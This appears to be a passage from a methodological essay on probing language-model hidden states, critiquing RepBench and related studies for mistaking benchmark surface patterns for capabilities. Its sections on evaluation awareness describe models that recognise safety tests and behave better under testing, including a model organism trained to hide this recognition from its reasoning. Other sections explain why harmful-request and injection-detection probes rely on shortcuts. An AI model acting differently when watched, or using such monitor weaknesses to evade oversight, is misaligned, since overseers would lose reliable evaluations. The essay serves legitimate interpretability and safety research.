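| Social pragmatic alignment | MirrorBenchAssets | Only an asset pointer |
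| Structured clinical diagnostic reasoning | M3CoTBench | Only an asset pointer |
| Pedagogical instruction generation | MMMC | The path of a video file about refraction |
| Conversational emotional reasoning | MME-Emotion | Eight emotion labels and the name of a video file |
| Regulatory and policy compliance | Copy_Benchmark | The name of a data type and an identifier |
| Long context information retrieval and grounding | HotpotQA | A question, with data-type names in place of the passages |
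| Faithful condensed summarization | Paper2Poster | The title of a research paper |
| Personalized user context integration | maple-personas | A request for decorating ideas, with nothing about the user |

Some benchmark items contain asset pointers, which are references to files stored elsewhere, such as images. NewtonBench-60K, for instance, consists of simulations of moving objects for training and testing video generators. A language model given one of its items receives the file reference but not the simulation.

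The HotpotQA record fails in a different way, because its passages are missing. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, which the records store as arrays. The printed text has "ndarray", a Python data type, where the titles and sentences belong. Only a short question comparing the careers of Paul Claudel and H. P. Lovecraft is left. A model could answer it from memory, and there is no long context to search. Li and colleagues tidied the excerpts for display, but they mark shortened records as truncated, and this one isn't marked.

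### What these records do to a probe

A file name requires no capability, so the label is false regardless of how the model processes the text. RepBench makes this worse by recording the hidden state of the last token, which in the MME-Emotion example is part of the ending ".mp4". That hidden state can include information from the emotion labels earlier in the text, but it could just as well reflect that the text is a file name.

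The earlier formula for averages gives an estimate of the effect on DiffMean. Suppose half of a target's positive texts are file names and almost none of the negatives are. The difference in frequency is then about 0.5, so the direction contains the vector for file names at about half strength. Any vector for the target would appear only to the extent that the remaining texts require the target capability.

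The test can also go wrong when a target has two benchmarks, because RepBench fits the probe on one and tests it on the other. If one benchmark consists of file names and the other of ordinary questions, the probe learns to recognise one kind of text and is tested on the other, so a low score would not be evidence about the target. If both consist of file names, the score could be very high just because the probe recognises file names.

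This makes the scores hard to interpret, as two targets from the first version show. "Social pragmatic alignment" and "structured clinical diagnostic reasoning" each have two benchmarks and 300 texts, and each has an asset pointer as its printed example. With DiffMean, their mean AUCs over the twelve models are 0.91 and 0.54, respectively. These scores may depend on whether the second dataset in each pair also contains pointers, so they don't establish that language models represent social alignment clearly and medical diagnosis hardly at all.

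A missing passage damages the label as much as it would if the text were more visibly broken. The decorating request under "personalized user context integration" is an ordinary question that anyone could ask, yet that target's mean AUC rounds to 1.00 in the first version. If most of the target's texts look like the printed one, the probe must be detecting something other than the use of personal context, perhaps the style of a short request to a chatbot.

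The printed examples don't show how common such records are. Li and colleagues print one example for each target, out of more than 46,000 texts, and call the examples representative without explaining how they chose them. At most 94 of the 353 dataset-target pairs have a printed example. An example is more informative about its own dataset, because records in the same dataset usually have the same fields and pass through the same rules. If one MirrorBenchAssets record is only a pointer, many of the others probably are too. Measuring the actual frequency would require counting such records in the full corpus, which Li and colleagues say is released. A simple search for file endings, data-type names and very short texts would find most of the obvious cases.

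### Positives and negatives

The positive texts for a target are all the texts filed under it. For the negatives, Li and colleagues collect texts without the target's label until they have roughly six times as many negatives as positives. They take at most 30 from any one dataset, which keeps a single large benchmark from dominating the pool. They then split the negatives once into halves, one for fitting the probe and one for testing it.

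The main illustration contrasts the painting problem from MATH with the BBQ question about two people who met for drinks. In a second illustration, the target capability is "contextual semantic disambiguation", or working out what an expression means in context. The positive example is a sentence about a music producer's constant faith in a singer, and the negative example is a series of short statements about who is thirsty, bored or hungry and which room they went to.

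Li and colleagues point out that neither illustration is a matched pair. The BBQ question is in the pool only because it lacks the mathematics label, not because it resembles the painting problem.

In the first version, formal mathematical reasoning has 900 positives from six benchmarks, so its pool would contain about 5,400 negatives from a large part of the remaining corpus. These include computer code, Turkish product reviews, tweets, medical exam questions and a few file names. The largest target, "Low resource cross lingual transfer", has 2,844 positives and can't reach the full ratio of six negatives per positive. The other 332 pairs of dataset and target can supply at most 30 negatives each, which gives 9,960 in total, or 3.5 for each positive.

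A text may involve an ability that it isn't labeled for. The first version labels MATH-lighteval, a copy of MATH, as "stepwise reasoning fidelity and verification". One of its printed problems asks for the largest value of $y$ that satisfies an equation. Unless this copy is also labeled for formal mathematical reasoning, its problems can serve as negatives for that target, and the probe would then have to score some MATH problems high and others low. The same applies to the GSM8K problem about Theo's change, which is labeled "uncertainty metacognition".

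Mislabelled negatives of this kind have little effect on the scores, because 30 texts are only about 0.6% of a pool of 5,400. Even five such datasets would make up less than 3%. But useful negatives, such as texts that resemble mathematics problems without requiring mathematics, would also be a small part of the pool, if it contains any. A probe could rank nearly all of them wrongly and still have a high AUC.

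The broad pool also affects what DiffMean computes. Since the negatives for most targets come from largely the same datasets, their average hidden state should be similar each time. If $\bar h_c$ is the average of the positives for target $c$, and $m$ is this nearly constant average of the negatives, then

$$w_c\approx \bar h_c-m,\qquad w_c-w_d\approx \bar h_c-\bar h_d .$$

The negatives cancel when we compare the directions for two targets $c$ and $d$. Each direction therefore describes how a few benchmarks differ from the average text in the corpus, including in subject matter, layout, and anything they require of a model.

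## How surface patterns pass for capabilities

A direction can look like a capability direction even if the capability contributes very little to it. One capability and one surface pattern are enough to show this. Write the hidden state of a text as

$$h=c\,a+s\,b+\text{noise},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the text requires the capability and 0 otherwise, $s$ is 1 if it has the surface pattern and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ are the vectors that these properties add to the hidden state. For problems from MATH, $s$ could stand for the dollar signs around formulas. With only these two properties, the earlier formula for DiffMean becomes

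$$w_{\text{DiffMean}}\approx(\bar c^{+}-\bar c^{-})\,a+(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-})\,b .$$

The barred letters are the shares of positive (+) and negative (−) texts that have each property.

### A worked case

Suppose every positive text has both properties and every negative text has neither. Both differences are then 1, and the direction is $a+b$. Suppose also that $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 3, so the surface pattern changes the hidden state three times as much as the capability does. We can write $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,3)$, which gives $w=(1,3)$, a vector of length $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. Its cosines with the two vectors are

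$$\cos(w,a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.32,\qquad \cos(w,b)=\frac{9}{3\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.95 .$$

The direction is nearly parallel to the surface pattern. The table gives the scores after dividing $w$ by its length. The threshold is 1.58, halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative examples.

| Text | Hidden state | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and surface pattern | (1, 3) | 3.16 | Accepted |
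| Surface pattern only | (0, 3) | 2.85 | Accepted |
| Capability only | (1, 0) | 0.32 | Rejected |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | Rejected |

The probe gets both mixed cases wrong. But if the test texts resemble the training texts, they include no mixed cases, and the AUC is 1.0.

The pattern can do this even when most positive texts lack it. Its length counts twice, once in the direction and once in the hidden state of the text the probe scores, so a length of 3 gives it nine times the weight of the capability. If 12% of the positives and none of the negatives have the pattern, a text with only the pattern still scores higher than a text with only the capability.

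Logistic regression gives the same direction in the first case, because no training text has one property without the other. If half the negatives have the surface pattern, DiffMean gives $(1, 1.5)$, and the halfway threshold still classifies all the negatives with the pattern as positive. But logistic regression with a weak penalty can get close to $(1,0)$, because only the capability now separates the two groups.

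The lengths 1 and 3 are invented, and in a real model $a$ and $b$ may also overlap. Researchers have to find or write texts that have only one of the two properties, because they can't measure either vector using texts in which the properties always occur together.

### Patterns in real benchmarks

Benchmarks contain many such patterns. In the table below, the text lengths come from Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), the fixed instructions from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), and the examples of topic and serialization from Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Serialization means turning structured data, such as a record with named fields, into a line of text.

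| Surface pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer options | MMLU questions come with four options, A to D |
| Fixed instructions | Prompts from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, begin with "Answer" or "Make" |
| Length | Items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K have a median of 248 characters, compared with 113 for users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |
| Notation | MATH problems have dollar signs around their formulas |
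| Language | RepBench's first version includes product reviews in Turkish |
| Topic | AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, asks about getting firearms illegally, while the general-purpose set Dolly asks about hardwood and softwood |
| Serialization | InjecAgent, a test of attacks on AI agents, prints tool calls and product records with their braces and quotation marks |

Some of these patterns are hard to separate from the capability even in principle. For example, an instruction to summarize a passage is a fixed string of words, but it also makes the text a summarization task. A probe for summarization therefore needs a separate control for the instruction.

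A dataset usually has several patterns, which together make up its fingerprint. Li and colleagues require two benchmarks for every target, which guards against the fingerprint of a single benchmark but not against patterns that both benchmarks share.

### Naming the dataset

Computer vision researchers measured dataset fingerprints long before anyone probed language models for capabilities. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name the collection an image came from. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) recounts that, with 1,000 images from twelve collections, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The same paper mentions a later classifier that identified which of four studies a brain scan came from with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

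Larger and more varied collections did not solve the problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks, typically using three large collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. With more training images, the classifier got better at identifying which collection an unseen image came from, so it had found patterns that run through a whole collection. Even a linear classifier on frozen features could reach 78% accuracy. That classifier is a probe in the sense used here, because the labels did not influence the features.

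*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that others have since applied the test to photographs of license plates, driving scenes and emotional images, and also cites a use in language processing. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) adapted it to identify which language model wrote a text. In probing, researchers often have a language model rewrite their texts to remove a surface pattern, and the rewrites may then contain other patterns typical of that model.

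High accuracy on such a test shows that a probe could rely on the dataset's identity, but not that it does, or that the features identifying the dataset are superficial. For example, MATH and BBQ are easy to tell apart partly because MATH requires mathematics.

Annotation artifacts, which are regularities that people leave in the items they write, are a related problem within a single dataset. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers asked to write a contradiction often used negative words such as "nobody". In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could correctly label about two thirds of the items in one such dataset without reading the first sentence, compared with about a third by guessing. Balepur and colleagues later studied how language models answer multiple-choice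 questions without seeing the question. Taking positives and negatives from the same benchmark removes differences between datasets, but it doesn't remove these artifacts.

Fomin tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a text came from using a model's hidden states. He compiled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, some malicious and some benign. The malicious texts include requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in emails or web data to hijack an AI agent. The classifier reached 89% accuracy on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder.

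Surface patterns are a particular danger when a dataset has only one class. Fomin merged two similar datasets for his main tests, and of the remaining 17, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. For those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also gives the label. A probe could learn that texts laid out like Enron emails are benign without learning anything about attacks.

To see whether the malicious-text probe relied on such features, Fomin refitted it with each dataset left out in turn. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

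$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full probe but only 0.4 once the Enron emails are removed, its retention is at most 0.2. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards one class to counting towards the other. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the top features, depending on the model, were shortcuts that relied on particular datasets. Some identify a dataset outright, such as a feature for email layout. Others occur in many datasets but predict the label only because of which datasets are in the collection.

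However, a low retention value does not prove that a feature is a surface pattern. When two features carry much the same information, removing a dataset can shift weight from one to the other even if both concern the attack itself. Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training, but *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes the earlier work as finding that the shortcuts do not causally account for this gap. New datasets also contain new kinds of attack, which could lower a probe's score even if it ignored fingerprints.

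### Recognising a test or recognising a format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, or deployment. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than with real users. Asking the model whether a prompt is a test can suggest the answer, so researchers have looked for the distinction in hidden states.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) fitted directions on six sets of contrasting texts at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It used questions labelled as testing or deployment to choose the best layer for each set. The probe used in the rest of the paper had an AUC of 0.816 on those questions, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length, 0.598 for one that counted special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. The paper concluded that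 the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

They then applied this probe to four datasets for studying deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance, 80.6% of those about role-playing and 37.0% of those in the AI Liar dataset. If the probe tracks what the model represents internally, the model represents most of these safety tests as artificial.

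A probe can still outperform both length and special-character counts by detecting another surface pattern, such as layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe classified real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. Their further checks compared benchmarks such as TruthfulQA with real user requests, so format again varied with purpose.

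#### The 2×2 experiment

Devbunova separated the two with a design that crosses purpose with format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
| Conversational format | Opening turns from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Users' first messages from ShareGPT |

The standard probe learns from the benchmark items and the original ShareGPT messages, which differ in both respects. They also differed in length, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark items into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 texts on each side. She did not match the other two sets for length. The rewritten requests are slightly longer, and the MuTual turns are shorter.

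For the rewrites, the language model DeepSeek-V3 first sorted user requests by the benchmark they could fit, and Devbunova dropped those that fit none. DeepSeek then turned the rest into benchmark items, for example by adding four answer options to an MMLU-style question. Its instructions were to keep the user's purpose and not to present the text as an evaluation.

Some early rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek had filled in. Removing these answers raised the share of rewrites that the probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94–95%, perhaps because real benchmark prompts usually leave the answer blank.

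Devbunova fitted logistic regression probes to the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows what share of each set the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark items | MuTual turns | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Like the probe in the worked case, the standard probe classifies texts by their format rather than their purpose when the two conflict. The results are almost the same at the other reported layers, from 8 to 31, with 94.3 to 94.6% of the rewritten requests classified as evaluation.

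The probe could instead be responding to formal language, since benchmark items are usually more formal than chat messages. To test this, Devbunova had DeepSeek rewrite the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without adding a benchmark layout. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it seems to respond to layout rather than tone. The result also makes it less likely that the probe was detecting DeepSeek's writing, since DeepSeek wrote both kinds of rewrite.

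#### Paired training

To correct this, Devbunova trained the probe on all four sets, with both evaluation sets as one class and both deployment sets as the other. The formula at the start of this section shows why this can work. If equal shares of the positives and negatives have the benchmark format, then $\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}=0$, and $b$ drops out of the DiffMean direction. The format is also of little use to a logistic regression, because it no longer predicts the label. After paired training, the share of rewritten requests that the probe wrongly classified as evaluation fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

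However, Devbunova tested this probe on a random fifth of the same four sets, so it could do well by learning which sources belong on which side. Rewriting balances the format but leaves other signs of the source, such as the topics of the requests. The probe could still use these to label MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual as evaluation and ShareGPT as deployment.

The MuTual result may be a real case of this problem. Devbunova acknowledges that MuTual was only a stand-in for conversational evaluation, and she used only the first turn of each dialogue. An opening line alone gives a reader little reason to think of a test, so the standard probe's 0% on these texts is not clearly a mistake. The paired probe's 100% is more surprising, and the probe could have reached it by detecting MuTual's style or its short turns.

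Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes misclassified all 920 prompts as deployment, which she gives as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. This is also the study's only check of the paired probe on evaluation sets from new sources. However, the prompts are direct requests that a real malicious user could send, so the text alone may not show that they belong to a test.

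The label "evaluation" is a problem here because it describes how someone uses a text, as "uncertainty metacognition" does for the GSM8K problem about Theo's change. A student and a researcher might enter the same GSM8K problem into a chatbot, but only the researcher is running a test. No probe can separate the two cases, because the texts are identical.

#### Two later tests

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's four sets to test the models' own answers instead of probes. Across 32 valid runs on 5,733 prompts, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on the 2×2 sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models nearly always recognised evaluation prompts in benchmark format, but they also mistook nearly all the rewritten user requests for evaluations.

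So the models appear to make the same mistake as the standard probe, which partly changes how to read Devbunova's result. A direction that tracks benchmark format may be a fair guide to whether the model takes a prompt for a test, even though it is a poor guide to whether the prompt is one. For safety researchers, it is often more important to know what the model takes the prompt to be.

Nayan and colleagues also report evidence in favour of probes. They trained a logistic regression probe on prompts from the question set Nguyen and colleagues used to choose their layers, then tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where rewriting reduced the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 0.575 to 0.338. They conclude that the model represents the difference between evaluation and deployment independently of format.

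The result counts against explanations based on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against other surface patterns, because all the prompts come from one question set and a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the topic. In an exploratory analysis, Nayan and colleagues compared the internal features of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, on the two kinds of prompt. Most of the features that differed strongly concerned formatting.

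Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the model itself recognised it as an evaluation, not by the prompt's source. To get these labels, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, but never to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The trained model is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a property so they can study it. The team then fitted ten probes to the original Qwen model and tested whether the probes could predict the sign from the trained model's hidden states.

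The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four datasets. Four directions from contrasting prompts, such as statements that the user is real or an evaluator, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on BBH but only 0.477 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A probe can score this high on BBH by detecting differences between two fixed instructions, because whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

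The model organism also relies heavily on format. When told in a system prompt that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, it produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts. Adding to the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. The sign therefore depends on more than format, but without such a hint the model seems to produce it mainly in response to exam-style questions.

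The probes did surprisingly poorly given how obvious the cues were. The extra training may have changed the model's hidden states, so that directions from the original model no longer fitted. A probe that separates two kinds of dataset may therefore fail to show how a model interprets an individual prompt, though the low scores don't establish that the information is missing.

### Harmful words and harmless requests

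Probes for malicious requests face the same difficulty. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. These probes scored almost perfectly on random splits, as did simple classifiers based on word sequences. Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread".

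The probes classified between 63 and 92% of the new texts as malicious, depending on the model and dataset, although a probe that responds to harm should classify them as harmless. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless texts to remove their original instruction pattern. The table gives the share of texts that the probes classified correctly when the harmless training data came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

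| Texts | Gemma-3-4b-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful originals | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| AdvBench, harmless versions | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| AdvBench, harmless versions paraphrased | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench, harmful originals | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| HarmBench, harmless versions | 24.5% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| HarmBench, harmless versions paraphrased | 90.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

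Individual words also caused false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. This fits their finding that even at the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, probes reached 94.2 to 97.9% accuracy on texts from the training datasets.

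The evidence for instruction patterns is less complete than the table makes it appear, because the comparison has no paraphrased harmful requests. If the probes also classified those as harmless, their high accuracy on the paraphrased texts would only mean that they label anything GPT-4o paraphrases as harmless. The harmless versions can also be odd, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding words.

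Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, and they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they report these answers only for the original datasets, on which the probes also did well. A fair comparison would require asking the models about requests like "How to make a bread" too.

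#### Rewriting the vocabulary

An experiment with Olmo 3 7B, an open model, helps separate the effects of words from those of sentence structure. The researchers used 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, the first from before it had learned anything. For each one, they computed DiffMean directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations. The harmful texts came from one dataset, BeaverTails, and the harmless ones from another, Alpaca.

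The probe's AUC was already very high near the start of the model's training. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but different words still produce different hidden states, and a linear direction can use those differences to separate the labels. An untrained model is therefore a useful control. If a probe works on one, the labels must be predictable from something the model did not have to learn.

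The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, keeping the meaning. For some kinds of harm, the early AUC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed close to 1.0 even in the untrained model, so the rewriting hadn't removed every surface cue. After instruction tuning, the AUC was high on the rewritten prompts for all seven kinds. A trained model's directions therefore don't depend entirely on the words in the training prompts, though they could still depend on surface cues that survived the rewriting.

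The same researchers also tried Wang and colleagues' texts. When they compared harmful requests with the harmless versions that kept the same structure, the untrained model scored near chance, and the AUC rose during training. When they used the paraphrased harmless versions instead, high scores again appeared early in training. This supports the objection to the figures for paraphrased texts. Paraphrasing only the harmless texts gives them a new surface pattern, and a direction can separate them from the harmful ones by that pattern.

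A direction can rank harmful requests above their harmless versions even when a probe mistakes most of the harmless versions for malicious ones, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. In the worked case, a text with both properties scores 3.16 and a text with only the surface pattern scores 2.85, so the ranking is perfect, but both scores are well above the threshold of 1.58. A probe can therefore respond a little to harm and have a high AUC but still be useless for detecting harmful requests, because the surface pattern alone is enough to put a text over the threshold.

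#### Adding the same instruction to every text

David and Fomin instead added the same short instruction to the end of every text and recorded the hidden state at the end of the instruction. They used 13 benchmarks and tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. In one version, the instruction is to classify the input as malicious or benign. In another, it is to classify the input as A or B, with no explanation of what the letters mean.

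For Llama-3.1-8B, the first instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 percentage points and the meaningless letters raised it by 3.6. An unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference, so giving every text the same ending was not enough by itself to produce the gain. For Gemma-4-12B, the gains were 3.2 points with the real labels and 2.7 with the letters, but even the ocean fact added 1.3. The gains for Qwen3.5-9B were small, partly because its probe's AUC was already close to the maximum.

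The letters A and B have no connection with attacks, so the improvement can't come from trigger words in the added instruction. But the instruction could still help the probe detect features of the request that correlate with harm in these benchmarks, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

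## Pooling several benchmarks for one capability

A direction fitted on one benchmark reflects that benchmark's surface patterns as well as the labeled capability. RepBench tries to reduce this by averaging over several benchmarks with the same label. The average keeps what the benchmarks have in common, which may be the capability, a shared style, or both.

### RepBench's average

Li and colleagues first standardize the hidden states, so that each of their numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole corpus. For each target, they average the hidden states within each benchmark, average the results with equal weight, and scale the final vector to length 1:

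$$\bar h_b=\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_b}h_{b,i},\qquad u=\frac1m\sum_{b=1}^{m}\bar h_b,\qquad v=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The target has $m$ benchmarks, benchmark $b$ has $n_b$ texts, and $h_{b,i}$ is the standardized hidden state for text $i$ of that benchmark.

Equal weighting matters when the benchmarks differ in size. Suppose one source has 2,000 texts with mean $a$, and another has 100 texts with mean $b$. A plain average over all the texts is

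$$\frac{2000\,a+100\,b}{2100}\approx 0.95\,a+0.05\,b,$$

which is almost entirely the first benchmark. RepBench's average is $0.5\,a+0.5\,b$.

Weighting the two means equally increases random error, because the 100 texts now count for half the result. If individual texts vary equally around the two means, the error variance is about five and a half times that of the plain average. RepBench's imbalances are milder, since each dataset seems to supply at most 150 texts. In the first version, "adversarial robustness" has 170 texts from two benchmarks, so one of them could have supplied as few as 20.

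### What averaging removes

To see what pooling can achieve, write the mean hidden state of benchmark $b$ as

$$\bar h_b=t+g+e_b .$$

Here $t$ is the target's contribution, $g$ is the style common to that target's benchmarks, and $e_b$ is the style of this benchmark alone. For formal mathematical reasoning, $g$ might include typeset formulas, and $e_b$ might include one competition's way of wording its questions. Averaging $m$ benchmarks gives

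$$t+g+\frac1m\sum_{b=1}^{m}e_b .$$

If the individual styles are independent and average to zero, the variance of the last term is $1/m$ of its value for one benchmark. The vectors $t$ and $g$ do not change.

Now suppose a researcher builds two pools for the same target from different benchmarks, with $m$ in each. If all the parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the pools is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2/m}.$$

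The table uses squared lengths of 1 for $t$, 1 for $g$ and 4 for each $e_b$.

| Benchmarks per pool | Squared length left of $e$ | Cosine between the two pools | Cosine between a pool and $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The pools agree better as they grow, but $t$ and $g$ always contribute equally to the agreement. Even with unlimited benchmarks, the pooled vector is 45 degrees away from the target's vector. The agreement would also be the same if $t$ were zero and $g$ had a squared length of 2. Rising agreement is therefore evidence that the benchmarks have something in common, but it doesn't show whether what they have in common is the capability.

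The choice of benchmarks determines which patterns belong to $g$. If only some of the mathematics benchmarks typeset their formulas, typeset formulas belong to $e$ instead of $g$, and averaging reduces their effect. Two benchmarks with very different layouts may therefore be more useful than six that look alike.

### Benchmarks that are not independent

The calculation assumes that every benchmark has its own style, which is false for benchmarks that draw on the same problems. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and MBPP+ is a subset of them with more tests of the answers. The probe texts contain only the exercises, so the extra tests don't affect the hidden states. MATH500 and MATH-lighteval both take their problems from MATH.

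A copy can make a pool worse. With two independent benchmarks, the squared length left of $e$ is 2. Adding a copy of the first one gives its style two thirds of the weight, and the remainder rises to

$$\frac{2^2+1^2}{3^2}\times 4\approx 2.22 .$$

If the copies end up in different pools, they also inflate the agreement between the pools. The directions from MATH and MATH500 would probably have a cosine similarity near 1 whether or not the model represented mathematical reasoning.

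RepBench's first version lists many related datasets under different targets. For example, it lists MBPP under "informal to formal specification" but MBPP+ under "specification to code synthesis", and it lists two subsets of SWE-bench under "repository context aware code generation" and "contamination robust generalization". The catalogue doesn't describe how such datasets derive from one another.

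Some datasets serve two targets directly, which makes the pooled vectors for those targets more similar. StrategyQA is one of two sources for each of its two targets. If all the benchmark means were perpendicular and equally long, StrategyQA alone would give the two targets a cosine of 0.5. That is higher than the 0.33 between two single benchmarks for the *same* target in the table above. CulturalBench is one of three sources for each of its two targets, which would give a cosine of 0.33 under the same assumptions.

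Different benchmarks can also come from the same people. Many of the same researchers wrote MMLU and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and both datasets are in RepBench. A team may reuse its annotator instructions or layout, so benchmarks with different names and items may still share a style.

A shared template is a more visible link between benchmarks. In RepBench's second version, the texts from three summarization benchmarks originally all ended with "Summarize it faithfully and concisely." This is an extreme case of $g$, because RepBench reads the hidden state at the end of the text. Li and colleagues replaced the sentence with a different paraphrase for each benchmark and tested three readouts on three models. The AUC on held-out benchmarks was between 0.9985 and 1.0000 before the change and between 0.9947 and 1.0000 after it.

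The exact wording therefore wasn't necessary. But every text still ends with a request for a summary, and a probe could detect that request even if the model couldn't summarize anything. The first version used different texts, and "faithful condensed summarization" scored below 0.65 there on all twelve models. Its printed example is only the title of a paper. Explicit requests may account for much of the improvement, although other changes to the corpus could also have contributed.

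### Retrieval with one, two and three benchmarks

In the second version, Li and colleagues tested whether pooling benchmarks makes a target easier to recognise. They used the 16 targets with at least six benchmarks, enough for two separate pools of up to three each. For the vector from one pool, they measured how often the most similar vector from the other pools belonged to the same target (top-1 retrieval). They averaged the results over 300 repeated splits and twelve models.

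| Benchmarks per pool | Top-1 retrieval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.339 |
| Chance | 0.0625 |

Retrieval improves with each additional benchmark, and the second gain is smaller than the first, as expected from the formula. This supports pooling as a way to reduce the influence of individual benchmarks. Still, with three benchmarks per pool, the most similar vector belongs to the wrong target about two-thirds of the time.

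Recognising broad types of text could produce the same scores. Suppose the vectors show only which of $G$ groups, such as code or non-English text, a target belongs to, and the choice within the group is a random guess. The expected success rate is then $G/16$, whatever the sizes of the groups. A score of 0.339 corresponds to between five and six groups.

The targets with many benchmarks are easy to group this way. Those in the first version include "code semantic understanding", "semantic preserving code translation", "low resource cross lingual transfer" and "cross lingual factual grounding". If the second version uses similar targets, a vector that reflected only code or foreign languages would be enough to rule out most of the 16 candidates. A harder test would use only targets with similar texts, such as several kinds of reasoning about short English stories.

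### Clusters of pooled vectors

Li and colleagues also looked at how the pooled vectors of all 94 targets group together. They measured the quality of a clustering with the silhouette score. For each vector $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)} .$$

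A vector at an average distance of 1 from the others in its own cluster and 4 from those in the nearest other cluster has a silhouette of 0.75. A value near 0 means that the vector lies between clusters, and a negative value means that it would fit better in another cluster. Averaging the silhouette over all vectors gives a score that can be used to compare different numbers of clusters.

In the first version, the average for individual texts keeps rising as the number of clusters increases. After pooling, it peaks at 4 to 15 clusters, depending on the model. This happens in all twelve models, and Li and colleagues conclude that pooling exposes a coarse structure that differs from model to model.

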